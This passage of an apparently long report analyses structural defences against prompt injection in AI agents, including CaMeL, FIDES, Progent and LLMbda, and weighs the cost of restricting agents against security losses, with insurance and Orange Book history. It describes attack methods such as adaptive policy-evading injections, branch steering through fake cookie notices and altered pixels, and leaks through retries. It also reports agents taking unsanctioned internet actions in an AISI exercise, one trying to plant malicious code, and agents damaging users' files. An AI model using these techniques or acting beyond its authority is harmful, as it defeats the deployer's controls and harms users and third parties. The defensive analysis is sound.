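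This definition is weaker than it sounds because it covers which secrets an attacker could tell apart using some input, not how much she learns from one attempt. If an assistant tells correspondents whether a guessed code is correct, it still counts as secure when an injection makes it reveal the whole code, because the attacker could have guessed the code. The definition also doesn't cover injections that do damage without leaking anything, such as by deleting files.

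The proof applies only to deployments that satisfy seven assumptions, and ordinary product features can break them:

| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Trusted software runs the plan | The model can skip or change steps |
| Every tool call and untrusted read passes the check | The agent has a browser that the check doesn't control |
| Untrusted text reaches the model only after the check allows the read | The software loads a page first and checks it afterwards |
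| A refused call has no effect the attacker can see | An error message reveals the refusal |
| The attacker can't observe the agent's internal steps | Displaying an answer loads an image from the attacker's server |
| A new session keeps nothing from the old one | Saved memory brings back text from an earlier session |
| The attacker can't write to trusted sources | A "trusted" calendar accepts outsiders' invitations |

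An office assistant with saved memory, a browser and a shared calendar would need changes before this proof said anything about it.

### Who decides what is trusted

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a guarantee needs labels. Suppose a manager and an attacker write documents with identical wording. A defence that uses only the wording and the user's request has to treat both documents the same way, so it either blocks the manager's or follows the attacker's. To do better, it needs a label recording who wrote each document.

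One proposed system allows an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to take that action. This provably keeps the agent within the permissions of everyone who influenced it, but only if the system records authorship accurately. If Ana copies Eve's text into a new document and the system records only Ana as the author, it won't check Eve's permissions and can allow an action that Eve isn't permitted to take. The same can happen when a user pastes a stranger's text into a request.

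Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail where someone has to decide which header, passage or other agent to trust. For example, if a coworker forwards a supplier's email, software that labels messages by sender will trust the supplier's words, and software that labels each passage has to work out where the coworker's words stop.

A checkpoint that inspects only tool calls also can't track how the model turned untrusted text into a value such as a recipient's address. FIDES avoids this problem by labelling the planner's whole context. A deployer can make labelling errors less dangerous by treating pasted and unlabelled text as untrusted, but the agent will then block more legitimate work.

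### Who writes the policy

A system with perfect labels can still enforce a bad policy. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof doesn't show that a company gave the right people the right permissions. Even someone with permission to make payments can pay the wrong amount.

Small differences between policies can affect how much private data an attacker gets. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply and the system treats this as permission for the next email, whatever it contains. An injected call can then use up the approval by sending private data, so the system blocks the user's real reply. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the injected call fails, although an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data matches the reply.

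Progent adds another weakness, because a language model writes the policy that Progent's code enforces. Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this, using eight user tasks in each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace settings. They ran the study three times. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted as the agent and wrote the policies. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that was already authorised, so that the policy model would allow it.

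| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. About one in nine attacks on Slack still succeeded, presumably because the model had written a policy that allowed what the attacker wanted. The defended agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

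The result for the adaptive attack is weaker evidence than it looks. That attack did worse than the standard one, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording meant to reassure the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one handwritten template and didn't test attacks that use only calls the policy already allows. The workspace results don't show whether Progent works, since the undefended agent resisted every attack there. The company behind the study also bases its security products on this kind of defence.

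Still, the figures from Narisetty and colleagues are similar to the 0.5% to 4.2% that Progent's developers reported for their own adaptive attacks, using GPT-4o. By contrast, adaptive attacks beat most of the filters and trained models that Nasr and colleagues tested. Narisetty and colleagues conclude only that their result is consistent with external checks being harder to beat.

### Whether every action passes the check

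Progent works most naturally when each action has a name and a few clearly marked arguments, as in AgentDojo. Command-line actions are much harder to restrict, because a single free-text command can read a file, change it and send it somewhere.

*INFUSE* tests this case with agents that do all their work by typing commands. Its researchers adapted Progent so that software breaks each command into recognisable operations and checks them against a list based on the user's request. They also built a simplified control from CaMeL's central idea, without its full interpreter, and tested each control on 200 combinations of task and attack per model.

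| Model | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
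| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Neither control measurably reduced attack success for any model. The only clear change was an increase with Progent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Progent also lowered task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with data. By contrast, attacks succeeded 55% less often against the small version of Meta SecAlign, a model retrained to resist injection, than against the original Llama model, and 74% less often against the large version.

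The researchers limit their conclusion to their own command-line adaptations. The way they scored attacks is another reason for caution. A language model judged an attack successful if the planted text influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and under the matching instructions for human annotators, unsuccessful attempts counted too. A gate stops a harmful command from running, but the model can still attempt it. The score can therefore count a blocked attack as a success, whereas retraining lowers the score by making attempts rarer.

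These results show that a control that works with named tools can be nearly unusable on a command line, although the controls may still have prevented some harm. A deployer who wants a guarantee should probably replace the command line with a few specific tools before adding a policy.

Even when every action stays inside a boundary, the boundary may allow too much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times on isolated machines (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and one agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. None of the agents broke out of the isolated environment. They used internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed so that they could download tools. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure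 rather than a containment failure.

AISI had also switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to the agent within the rules, so the incident doesn't show how often an office agent would misbehave. It does show how hard it is to grant narrow internet access. A list of approved sites might not have been enough, because GitHub both supplies software tools and accepts code from strangers.

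### Flaws in the tracking software

Information-flow control works only if the software carries every label along correctly. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in how the leading systems do this.

One gap in CaMeL is that a variable can leak information about a secret by staying unchanged. CaMeL makes a variable's label more restrictive when the program changes the variable because of a secret, but not when the program leaves it unchanged because of a secret. A public variable then keeps its public label, so the program can send it out. Computer scientists have known about this problem for decades.

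Another gap is outside CaMeL's interpreter. When a program fails, ordinary software that doesn't track labels runs the interpreter again. Whether a policy blocks the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. One bit is usually harmless, but repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

An outsider should find both gaps hard to exploit, because CaMeL's planner writes the program without reading untrusted text. The gaps matter more as evidence that careful researchers can build a system around a guarantee and still miss cases. In FIDES, the exceptions are deliberate. For example, one option lets through answers that have only a few possible values. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer of a single run can't tell whether such an answer was an intended exception or a real leak.

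LLMbda is a small programming language in which every value has a label and each exception is an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find. Its security properties are proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs cover the interpreter that actually calls the language model, which leaves much less room for the running software to differ from what was proved.

They also built an agent in this language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attempts across three models. Without attacks, the agent completed 65% to 75% of tasks, depending on the model. With two of those models, CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of tasks when its policy checks were off, and 37.5% with each model when the checks were on.

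This result is encouraging, but the comparison favours the new agent, which enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. There were also only 16 user tasks, so the margins of error are about 20 points. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted the attacks in all but 5 of 622 runs, so the attacks were too weak to show what the proofs add.

Like Prudentia, the new agent can endorse untrusted data, but it decides on its own what to endorse while writing its plan, before it sees any outside material. If a user asks it to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the agent has to endorse whatever account number the website shows, so an attacker who has altered the website gets the money. The proof still guarantees that the attacker can't use endorsement to extract secrets, but it doesn't protect the payment. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, completion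 fell by 10 to 13 points on the two models they tested.

### Steering an agent within its plan

A design can work as its developers intended and still leave an attacker some influence. Foerster and colleagues studied one form of this, which they call branch steering, in their adaptation of CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen. An attacker can't add a step to the prewritten plan, but can show the quarantined model something false so that the agent takes a branch the attacker prefers.

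In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a routine for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. In another test, small changes to the pixels of an advertisement misled the quarantined model about where to click.

Foerster and colleagues tried checking the model's answers against the page's underlying code and against a second model. The code check stopped the fake notice in one kind of advertisement but not in another. The altered pixels got past both checks. When told to look for a narrow range of tricks, the checkers missed others, but broadening the range made them flag too many legitimate pages.

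These tests left out the policies that CaMeL normally applies to each value, because a click at a certain position has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. A finance assistant with named tools can use such policies. Suppose it plans to pay an invoice if the quarantined model finds that the invoice matches an order. An attacker could falsify that finding, but a strict policy would block the payment because untrusted data influenced it. The policy would also block every genuine payment that depends on the same comparison, so the company would have to either make an exception to the policy or have a clerk approve these payments.

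### Whether a bounded failure is better

Foerster and colleagues reply that control-flow integrity is still worth having when branch steering is possible. An attacker can use only actions already in the plan, and the more specific the plan is, the more false observations the attacker has to coordinate. Dismissing a cookie notice is easy to exploit because many plans include it, while misdirecting a bank transfer might require several deceptions in a row. A person or a program can also inspect the plan before it runs.

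This is a good reply when the worst action in the plan is tolerable. If an assistant can only send one email to John, a successful attack produces a false email to John, and the company can decide in advance whether that is acceptable. But if the plan includes a payment to an account number taken from an invoice, the bound allows the fraud the company was worried about. Few clerks would read the long programs that screen-operating agents need, so inspection is also of limited help.

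Structural defences also tend to fail differently from probabilistic ones. An attack that exploits a gap in a fixed rule may work every time and against every company with the same configuration. But the defender can usually find the cause and close the gap permanently, as Salesforce did when it took back its lapsed domain. A developer who retrains a model after an attack can't be sure that a reworded version of the attack won't work.

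A bounded failure is therefore better if the deployer can name the worst outcome, can tolerate it, and has checked the assumptions behind the bound. Those assumptions are easiest to check when the bound comes from a simple restriction. A company can confirm in a few minutes that an assistant has no payment credentials, but it would need an expert to confirm that an interpreter tracks labels correctly through every branch of a program.

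### Testing the assumptions against adaptive attackers

No one has yet tested structural defences the way Nasr and colleagues tested filters and trained models. Narisetty and colleagues propose a test in which attackers would know the policy and automatically improve their text against it. The attackers would also try to get their text labelled as trusted, deceive the person who approves exceptions, and look for indirect leaks. The testers would record attack success, completed tasks, requests for approval and extra computation.

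Such a test should also include attackers who use only permitted calls, which Narisetty and colleagues plan to study next. It should use the strongest current models as both agents and attackers, and measure what happened to files, messages and money, so that a blocked attempt counts as a success for the defence.

Testers should trace each successful attack to the assumption that failed, because each failure needs a different remedy. If most successful attacks used calls that the policy allowed, deployers would need narrower policies but could keep the same checking software. If attackers mostly got their text labelled as trusted, better proofs about the interpreter would hardly help. If they regularly got forbidden calls past the check, the guarantee wouldn't be worth the tasks deployers give up for it.

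No test could cover everything a model might do, whereas a proof like the one in *Conflux* covers any behaviour. But Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that such a proof doesn't show that the software a company installed follows the proven rule, or that the company's permissions are sensible. A deployer would need to test the software and audit the permissions separately.

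## Rules for deciding, with a worked example

Once a deployer has measured how much work is lost to a restriction and checked what could invalidate the security guarantee, it can compare the average dollar value of the lost work with that of the security losses avoided. This works well when security losses are modest and fairly frequent, but it can go badly wrong when they are rare and ruinous.

### The break-even rule

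Suppose an agent receives N tasks a month, and each one it completes is worth v dollars. The unrestricted agent completes a share u of them and the restricted agent a share r. Attackers make A attempts a month, which succeed with probability p against the unrestricted agent and q against the restricted one. Each success costs L, and the restricted agent costs c more to run. The monthly value of each agent is then

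unrestricted: Nvu − ApL

restricted: Nvr − AqL − c

The restricted agent is worth more when

A(p − q)L > Nv(u − r) + c

The left side is the average loss the restriction prevents, and the right side is its cost in unfinished work and running expenses. Dividing both sides by A(p − q) gives the smallest loss per attack that justifies the restriction.

The value v is easy to overestimate. If a clerk finishes whatever the agent can't, each task the agent completes is worth only the clerk's time it saves, not the whole value of a paid invoice.

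This example uses invented figures for a finance assistant. The assistant gets 10,000 tasks a month worth $5 each, and attackers make 20 attempts a month, each with a 1% chance of success, so one attack succeeds every five months on average. The restriction stops every attack and adds no running cost, so q and c are zero. If it lowers the task completion rate by 7 percentage points, the company loses $3,500 of work a month, and the restriction is worthwhile if a successful attack would cost more than $17,500.

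| Change to the example | Monthly cost of restricting | Successful attacks prevented per month | Restriction pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points of completion lost | $3,500 | 0.20 | $17,500 |
| 23 points lost | $11,500 | 0.20 | $57,500 |
| Completion falls from 53% to zero | $26,500 | 0.20 | $132,500 |
| 7 points lost, q = 0.5% | $3,500 | 0.10 | $35,000 |
| 7 points lost, c = $4,000 | $7,500 | 0.20 | $37,500 |
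| 7 points lost, p = 0.2% | $3,500 | 0.04 | $87,500 |

The first three losses match real results from CaMeL's original test, strict types on bug fixing, and CaMeL with GPT-4o on AgentDyn. The risk of a fraudulent $60,000 transfer would justify the first two restrictions but not the third.

People who trust the newest models reach a different answer from the same rule because, as the last row shows, a model that resists attacks five times as well makes the threshold five times as high. But the deployer rarely knows p this precisely. After 720 attempts with no success, p could be zero, in which case no loss justifies the restriction, or 0.4%, in which case the threshold is $43,750.

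### Residual risk and running costs

Real restrictions don't always bring q to zero. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent left about a sixth of the original attack success rate. If it did the same here, the threshold would rise only from $17,500 to about $20,900. Even CaMeL let 20 of 13,935 attacks through in tests of small models by Xu and colleagues. A small remaining risk hardly changes the average, but it matters a lot if one successful attack would destroy the company.

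Removing the last fraction of risk can be very expensive. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), 0.4% of attacks succeeded against one pair of defences, and the system completed 77.5% of harmless tasks. With a stack of four defences, no attacks succeeded, but the system completed only 5.0% of harmless tasks. For the finance assistant's workload, moving from the pair to the stack would cost $36,250 a month and prevent about one successful attack a year, so it would be worthwhile only if L exceeded about $453,000. The company still wouldn't have a guarantee, because stopping every attack in a test doesn't show that the system's structure makes attacks impossible.

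Extra computation is usually the smallest cost. CaMeL's extra 2.2 cents per task in the *Trident* tests would come to $220 a month here and raise the threshold to $18,600. Xu and colleagues' own design used fewer tokens than the undefended agent (17,100 per task against 28,000), so c can be negative. Labour matters more. If the company spends $4,000 a month on an engineer's time to maintain policies, the threshold more than doubles, as the table shows.

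Published calculations sometimes leave out the largest cost, which is lost work. *CivicShield* (2026) estimates that its defences for a government chatbot would cost $1,100 to $5,500 a month at 100,000 queries. If an incident costs $10,000, the defences would pay for themselves by preventing one incident every two to nine months. This comparison includes the cost of computing but not the cost of questions that the chatbot wrongly refuses to answer. In the finance example, lost work costs 16 times as much as CaMeL's extra computation.

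### Where averages mislead

The rule uses a success rate per attempt, but attackers can retry. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%.

The right figure for the rule depends on the kind of loss. If every success diverts another payment, a hundred attempts produce 4.7 losses on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the first success exposes all of a hospital's records, later ones add little, so the expected loss is 0.63L, and using 4.7L would overstate it more than sevenfold. For repeatable fraud, 4.7L can be too low, because an attacker who finds wording that works will keep sending it until someone notices.

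Attackers also choose p and A. If the company lets its assistant make larger payments, L rises, and criminals will put more effort into attacking the assistant. A deployer therefore can't multiply last year's 20 attempts by this year's larger loss.

The deployer's own choices can raise L as well. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that gives more capable AI broader access to its systems. Let θ be the AI's capability, λ the severity of a breach, μ how ready the organisation is to use AI, α how widely the firm deploys it, and d its spending on security. Profit is

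(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

If the firm picks the best d, and λθ is greater than 1, the most profitable level of deployment is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Better AI lowers the best level of deployment whenever θ is less than λ. With λ and μ both equal to 4, raising θ from 1 to 4 cuts it from 2 to 1, and it returns to 2 only when θ reaches 9. Choi assumes the link between capability and access instead of measuring it. The effect disappears if the firm can upgrade the model without widening its permissions, which is a good argument for combining a strong model with narrow permissions.

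An average also doesn't show whether losses happen together. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing $100,000. Their combined expected loss is $2 million a year. If the losses are independent, about 20 companies have one each year, and the number very rarely exceeds 35. If the losses all depend on the same flaw, nobody loses anything in 98% of years, and in the other 2% the companies lose $100 million between them. Each company's break-even calculation is the same in both cases, but an insurer or a supplier that has promised to compensate everyone has a much higher risk of a very large payout in the second.

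The rule's most serious problem is that it doesn't account for losses the company can't survive. Suppose a successful attack would cost $5 million and bankrupt the firm, but has only a 0.05% chance of happening each month. The expected loss is $2,500 a month, less than the $3,500 of work the firm would lose by restricting the agent, so the rule favours the unrestricted agent. Over five years, the firm would gain $210,000 of work in exchange for a 3% chance of bankruptcy, a trade many owners would sensibly refuse.

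### Rules for losses a company can't average out

One alternative is to cap the loss. *RATION* (2026) describes a system that does this for each task. A language model assigns the user's request to a category, and the system combines limits based on similar past tasks with any limits in the request itself. Ordinary code then checks every call against these limits. Some apply to a single action, such as $200 per transfer, and others to a running total, such as three emails. Only a running total caps the damage, since a hijacked agent could keep making $200 transfers.

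A ceiling on losses can make other restrictions unnecessary. If the payment system limits the finance assistant's fraudulent losses to $10,000 a month, the expected loss is at most $2,000, and preventing it isn't worth giving up $3,500 of work. This reasoning doesn't apply to leaked secrets, because the losses they cause have no such ceiling.

A deployer can also ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case. This protects the deployer from a wrong estimate of p, but it would justify giving up almost any amount of useful work to prevent a slightly larger loss, however unlikely. It is more reasonable to first rule out any option whose worst plausible outcome the deployer couldn't survive, then apply the break-even rule to the rest. The first step also rules out the restricted system if a gap in its restrictions could bankrupt the deployer.

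Between averages and worst cases there are rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price an agent's risk as

(1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR₉₅

Here θ is an ordinary markup, λ is the weight on extreme losses, and CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The firm facing bankruptcy has about a 0.6% chance of losing $5 million in a year. Its expected annual loss is $30,000, but its CVaR₉₅ is $600,000. The restriction costs $42,000 a year, so even with no markup, any λ above 0.02 makes it worthwhile. Xu, Dai and colleagues tested weights of 0.3 and 1. The hard part is choosing λ, which is a judgement about how much risk the owners will bear and can't be determined by experiments on the agent.

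Categorical rules such as Meta's Rule of Two require no estimates. They are quick to apply and easy to audit, and a manager who wants to launch a product can't get around them by assuming a lower p. But they treat a possible loss of $50 the same as one of $5 million. They make most sense as a default for teams without good estimates, with the break-even rule reserved for exceptions that someone is willing to document.

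### The Gordon–Loeb limit on security spending

Companies often want to know how much to spend on security overall. The best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let B be the expected loss with no extra spending, and S(z) the fraction of that loss that remains after the firm spends z. The net benefit is

B × [1 − S(z)] − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Take the simple case S(z) = 1/(1 + αz), where α measures how productive the spending is. The best amount is then

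z = (√(αB) − 1)/α

The firm should never spend more than 25% of B. It should spend that full share, $100,000, when α = 0.00001 and B = $400,000. For the two broad families of S that Gordon and Loeb studied, the share never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, and is often much lower.

This result assumes that the firm cares only about averages, that the potential loss isn't catastrophic, and that the threat doesn't respond to the defence. It also assumes that the firm can buy security in small increments and that no finite amount of spending makes it perfectly secure. A structural restriction can violate these last two assumptions. The company either keeps the payment tool or removes it, and removing it eliminates that route to fraud.

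In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considers threats that a firm can remove entirely for a finite price. He finds cases where the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss, and 100% when he relaxes a technical condition on how smoothly risk falls. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov and Lelarge with later proofs that the 1/e limit holds whenever the logarithm of S is a convex function of z. A threat that falls to zero at a finite price doesn't meet that condition.

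*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the limit to agents and concludes that spending on controls shouldn't exceed about a third of expected harm. This is reasonable for things a company can buy a little more or less of, such as reviewers' hours, but it gives the wrong answer for an all-or-nothing restriction. If L is $20,000 in the finance example, the expected loss is $4,000 a month. Restriction prevents all of it for $3,500, so the company gains $500. A 37% limit would allow the company to spend only about $1,470, so it would reject the restriction despite this gain, and would keep rejecting it until L reached about $47,600.

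### The cost of approving every action

Many deployers would never run an unrestricted agent on its own. Their alternative is an agent whose every consequential action a person approves, so the labour belongs in the calculation. If the two agents need m_u and m_r approvals a month, and each approval costs w, restriction pays when

A(p − q)L + w(m_u − m_r) > Nv(u − r) + c

Suppose the finance assistant completes 84% of its tasks without restrictions and 77% with them. Kolluri and colleagues found that GPT-5 needed about three approvals for every four completed tasks without restrictions, and one for every eleven with them. At those rates, the unrestricted assistant would need 6,300 approvals a month and the restricted one 700. The restrictions save 5,600 approvals but cost $3,500 in lost work, so they break even if each approval costs 62.5 cents, which is 75 seconds of a clerk's time at $30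 an hour. If a proper check takes longer than that, the restrictions save money even if nobody ever attacks.

These rates come from a different design than the one that lost 7 points, so a deployer should count its own approvals. Having a person approve everything can still take a lot of staff time. At 75 seconds each, 6,300 approvals a month would take 131 hours, nearly a full-time job.

The clerk could save most of that time by clicking without reading, but then p would hardly fall. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 where the user had switched on automatic approval. Even attentive reviewers may disagree about what to stop. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa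 of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

A deployer can check whether human review provides the security it accepted a weaker system to get. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a request, then adding plausible but wrong proposals that the software blocks before they do harm. If reviewers approve these proposals, the agent is effectively running unsupervised, whatever the company's policy is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed it.

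It is also possible to work out which actions deserve a review. If h is the chance that an action is harmful and d the chance that the reviewer catches it, a review pays when

h × d × L > w

With one harmful action in 10,000, a 14% catch rate like the one in Anthropic's experiment, and 62.5 cents per review, L has to exceed about $44,600. If better information raised the catch rate to 70%, the threshold would fall to about $8,900. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives some evidence that better information helps. Showing reviewers the evidence behind a request produced most of the fall in unsafe approvals, and summarising the request's consequences seemed to help further, though with wide uncertainty. Those reviewers also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, which the company would have to count as lost work.

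Xu, Dai and colleagues applied a similar rule to 1,000 records of coding agent runs. Reviewing 18.8% of the runs reduced extreme losses as much as a panel of AI reviewers that intervened in 51.3%. They based their dollar loss estimates on public incidents rather than insurance claims, so the comparison between policies is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

### Splitting work by task

A company can decide separately for different kinds of work. Suppose 8,000 of the finance assistant's tasks are predictable, and restricting the agent lowers their completion rate by 2 percentage points. Another 2,000 depend on what the agent reads, and restricting it lowers their completion rate by 50 points. Sixteen of the monthly attacks arrive through the first group and four through the second.

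| Tasks | Monthly cost of restricting | Restriction pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 together | $5,800 | $29,000 |
| 8,000 predictable | $800 | $5,000 |
| 2,000 data-dependent | $5,000 | $125,000 |

If L is $25,000, restricting everything isn't worthwhile, but restricting only the predictable tasks saves $3,200 a month.

That saving disappears if attackers adapt and send all 20 attacks to the unrestricted agent. The expected loss is then back to $5,000 a month, and the company has given up $800 of work for nothing. So the unrestricted agent, which handles the unpredictable work, shouldn't have the permissions attackers want most. It could read a complicated email and draft a response, for example, while only the restricted agent can make payments. The software must also choose between the two agents before any untrusted text arrives, or the attacker's text may influence the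 choice.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies the same idea within a single task. An agent can't see its email-sending tool until an earlier step has confirmed the recipient. This helps only if the earlier step is trustworthy. In the paper's list of tools, reading a file can count as confirmation that someone has approved deleting it, which would be unsafe if a stranger wrote the file.

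Companies can also start a type of task under supervision and relax the supervision later. The scheme in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) lets a type of task run unattended after an unbroken series of approvals, and any rejection resets the count. The expected number of approvals is 202 for writing documentation and 965 for changing business logic. At 62.5 cents each, 965 approvals cost about $600, which is cheap for a task that occurs thousands of times a year, but a rare task might never qualify. A long record of approvals mainly shows that the agent is reliable under ordinary conditions, because an attacker may not have targeted it yet.

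### Waiting for better models

If restrictions or self-hosted models cost too much today, a company could postpone the decision, but this makes sense only if deploying now would create a cost it can't recover. Suppose a self-hosted agent completes 60% of the 10,000 tasks today and would complete 80% in three months. Waiting forgoes $90,000 of completed work, less running costs. The company should wait only if the setup costs more than that and it would have to discard the setup when the better model arrived. A system that lets the company swap models later weakens the case for waiting.

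Whether waiting helps also depends on the company's goal. A three-month lag means that open-weight models should soon match today's best hosted models, but the hosted models will have improved by then. A company that needs to meet a fixed standard can therefore expect to reach it, while one that wants to match its competitors may wait indefinitely. Waiting won't help if the system's design forbids the task. On AgentDyn, undefended agents improved with newer models, but CaMeL's completion rate stayed at zero.

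### What insurers will cover

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a premium, so for an insured company, the left side of the break-even rule becomes the reduction in its premium plus the reduction in the losses it still bears.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a pricing formula in which an insurer multiplies the severity of a loss by its probability and by how much the customer uses the agent. The insurer then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's sector and the risk of many simultaneous claims, and adds a profit margin. They argue that defences like CaMeL, which give deterministic guarantees, should earn a lower premium than filters that a creative attacker can get past. Several of the contributors work for insurers, and the lead author's company sells AI insurance and a certification standard, so they have an interest in this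 market growing.

Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. If AI insurers offered a 40% discount for a structural guarantee, the finance company's premium would have to be at least $8,750 a month for the discount alone to cover $3,500 of lost work. Smaller deployers would need other reasons to restrict their agents.

Premiums can also be well above the expected loss. The simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover ordinary claims, extreme losses, expenses and capital. In simulations by Xu, Dai and colleagues, pricing each task accurately wasn't enough to keep an insurer solvent. Charging for extreme losses raised its solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8% at the higher weight, but fewer customers bought the cover.

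Deployers can buy only limited insurance for AI losses. According to Trout and colleagues, specialist AI policies have limits of up to $50 million and tend to be expensive and narrow. Ordinary policies that don't mention AI may still cover some losses, but since January 2026 US insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions to general liability policies. The law firm Fenwick warns that as insurers narrow each type of policy separately, a company may find that none of them covers a particular loss.

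Cyber insurance is a poor fit for some losses caused by AI agents because it usually requires a security event such as unauthorised access. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of a company that authorises an agent to fix vulnerabilities, and the agent exposes sensitive data in the process, with no hacker involved. The insurer QBE said that a cyber policy still covers the losses when AI causes a conventional cyber incident. Most insurers are clarifying their policy wording instead of adding exclusions, but they have little claims data for setting premiums.

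The losses a deployer most needs to transfer may be the hardest to insure. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at model providers, because three providers account for more than 80% of the business market and one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers. An attack that works on every copy of a popular model might fall under such an exclusion. A deployer should ask whether its insurance covers such an attack before relying on it instead of a restriction.

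Insurance may also encourage restrictions. Xu, Dai and colleagues argue that an insurer can price an agent only if it has a defined role, bounded permissions and a record of comparable work, and that a general-purpose agent isn't insurable on its own. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block harmful calls and insure the remaining risk. A customer of such a firm would buy a restriction and a policy together, and would still have to count the legitimate calls that the insurer's software blocked.

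## How regulated industries made similar choices before AI agents

Buyers of military computers, nuclear control systems and encryption software faced a similar choice decades before AI agents. The product with the stronger guarantee did less than the ordinary one or came out later. Most military buyers turned down the computers with the strongest guarantees. Nuclear operators and federal agencies accepted the restrictions on their products, largely because the government required some form of protection.

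### The Orange Book and the VAX security kernel

Around 1970, the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to plan its occasional classified missions on computers that people without security clearance also used. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces the long effort to build a machine that could do this safely. In 1972, an expert panel estimated that not having one cost $100 million a year. The panel recommended building the system around a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to information, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough for people to analyse completely. Engineers called their implementation a security kernel.

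The kernel would enforce mandatory controls, which users couldn't override. A program that had read a secret file couldn't write to any file that people with lower clearance could read. FIDES's permitted flow policy applies much the same rule to AI agents.

The Defense Department published its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and made them a standard in 1985. The criteria had seven classes, from D (minimal protection) up to A1, and the government evaluated commercial products against them. The department expected vendors to start at C2 and work their way up, but few did, based on the sum of Lipner's yearly figures.

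| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users control who may access their files; C2 also requires audit records | 33 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | Mandatory controls in a more rigorously structured system | 11 |
| A1 | Formal proof that the design fits a model of security | 4 |

Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, the classes meant for the Air Force's original problem. These figures overstate the number of products, because some went through evaluation more than once.

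Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, sought an A1 rating for a security kernel for its VAX computers. It conceived the project in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984, and began full field tests in late 1989. The developers kept their machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, compared with about 1,000 instructions in a demonstration kernel from the 1970s.

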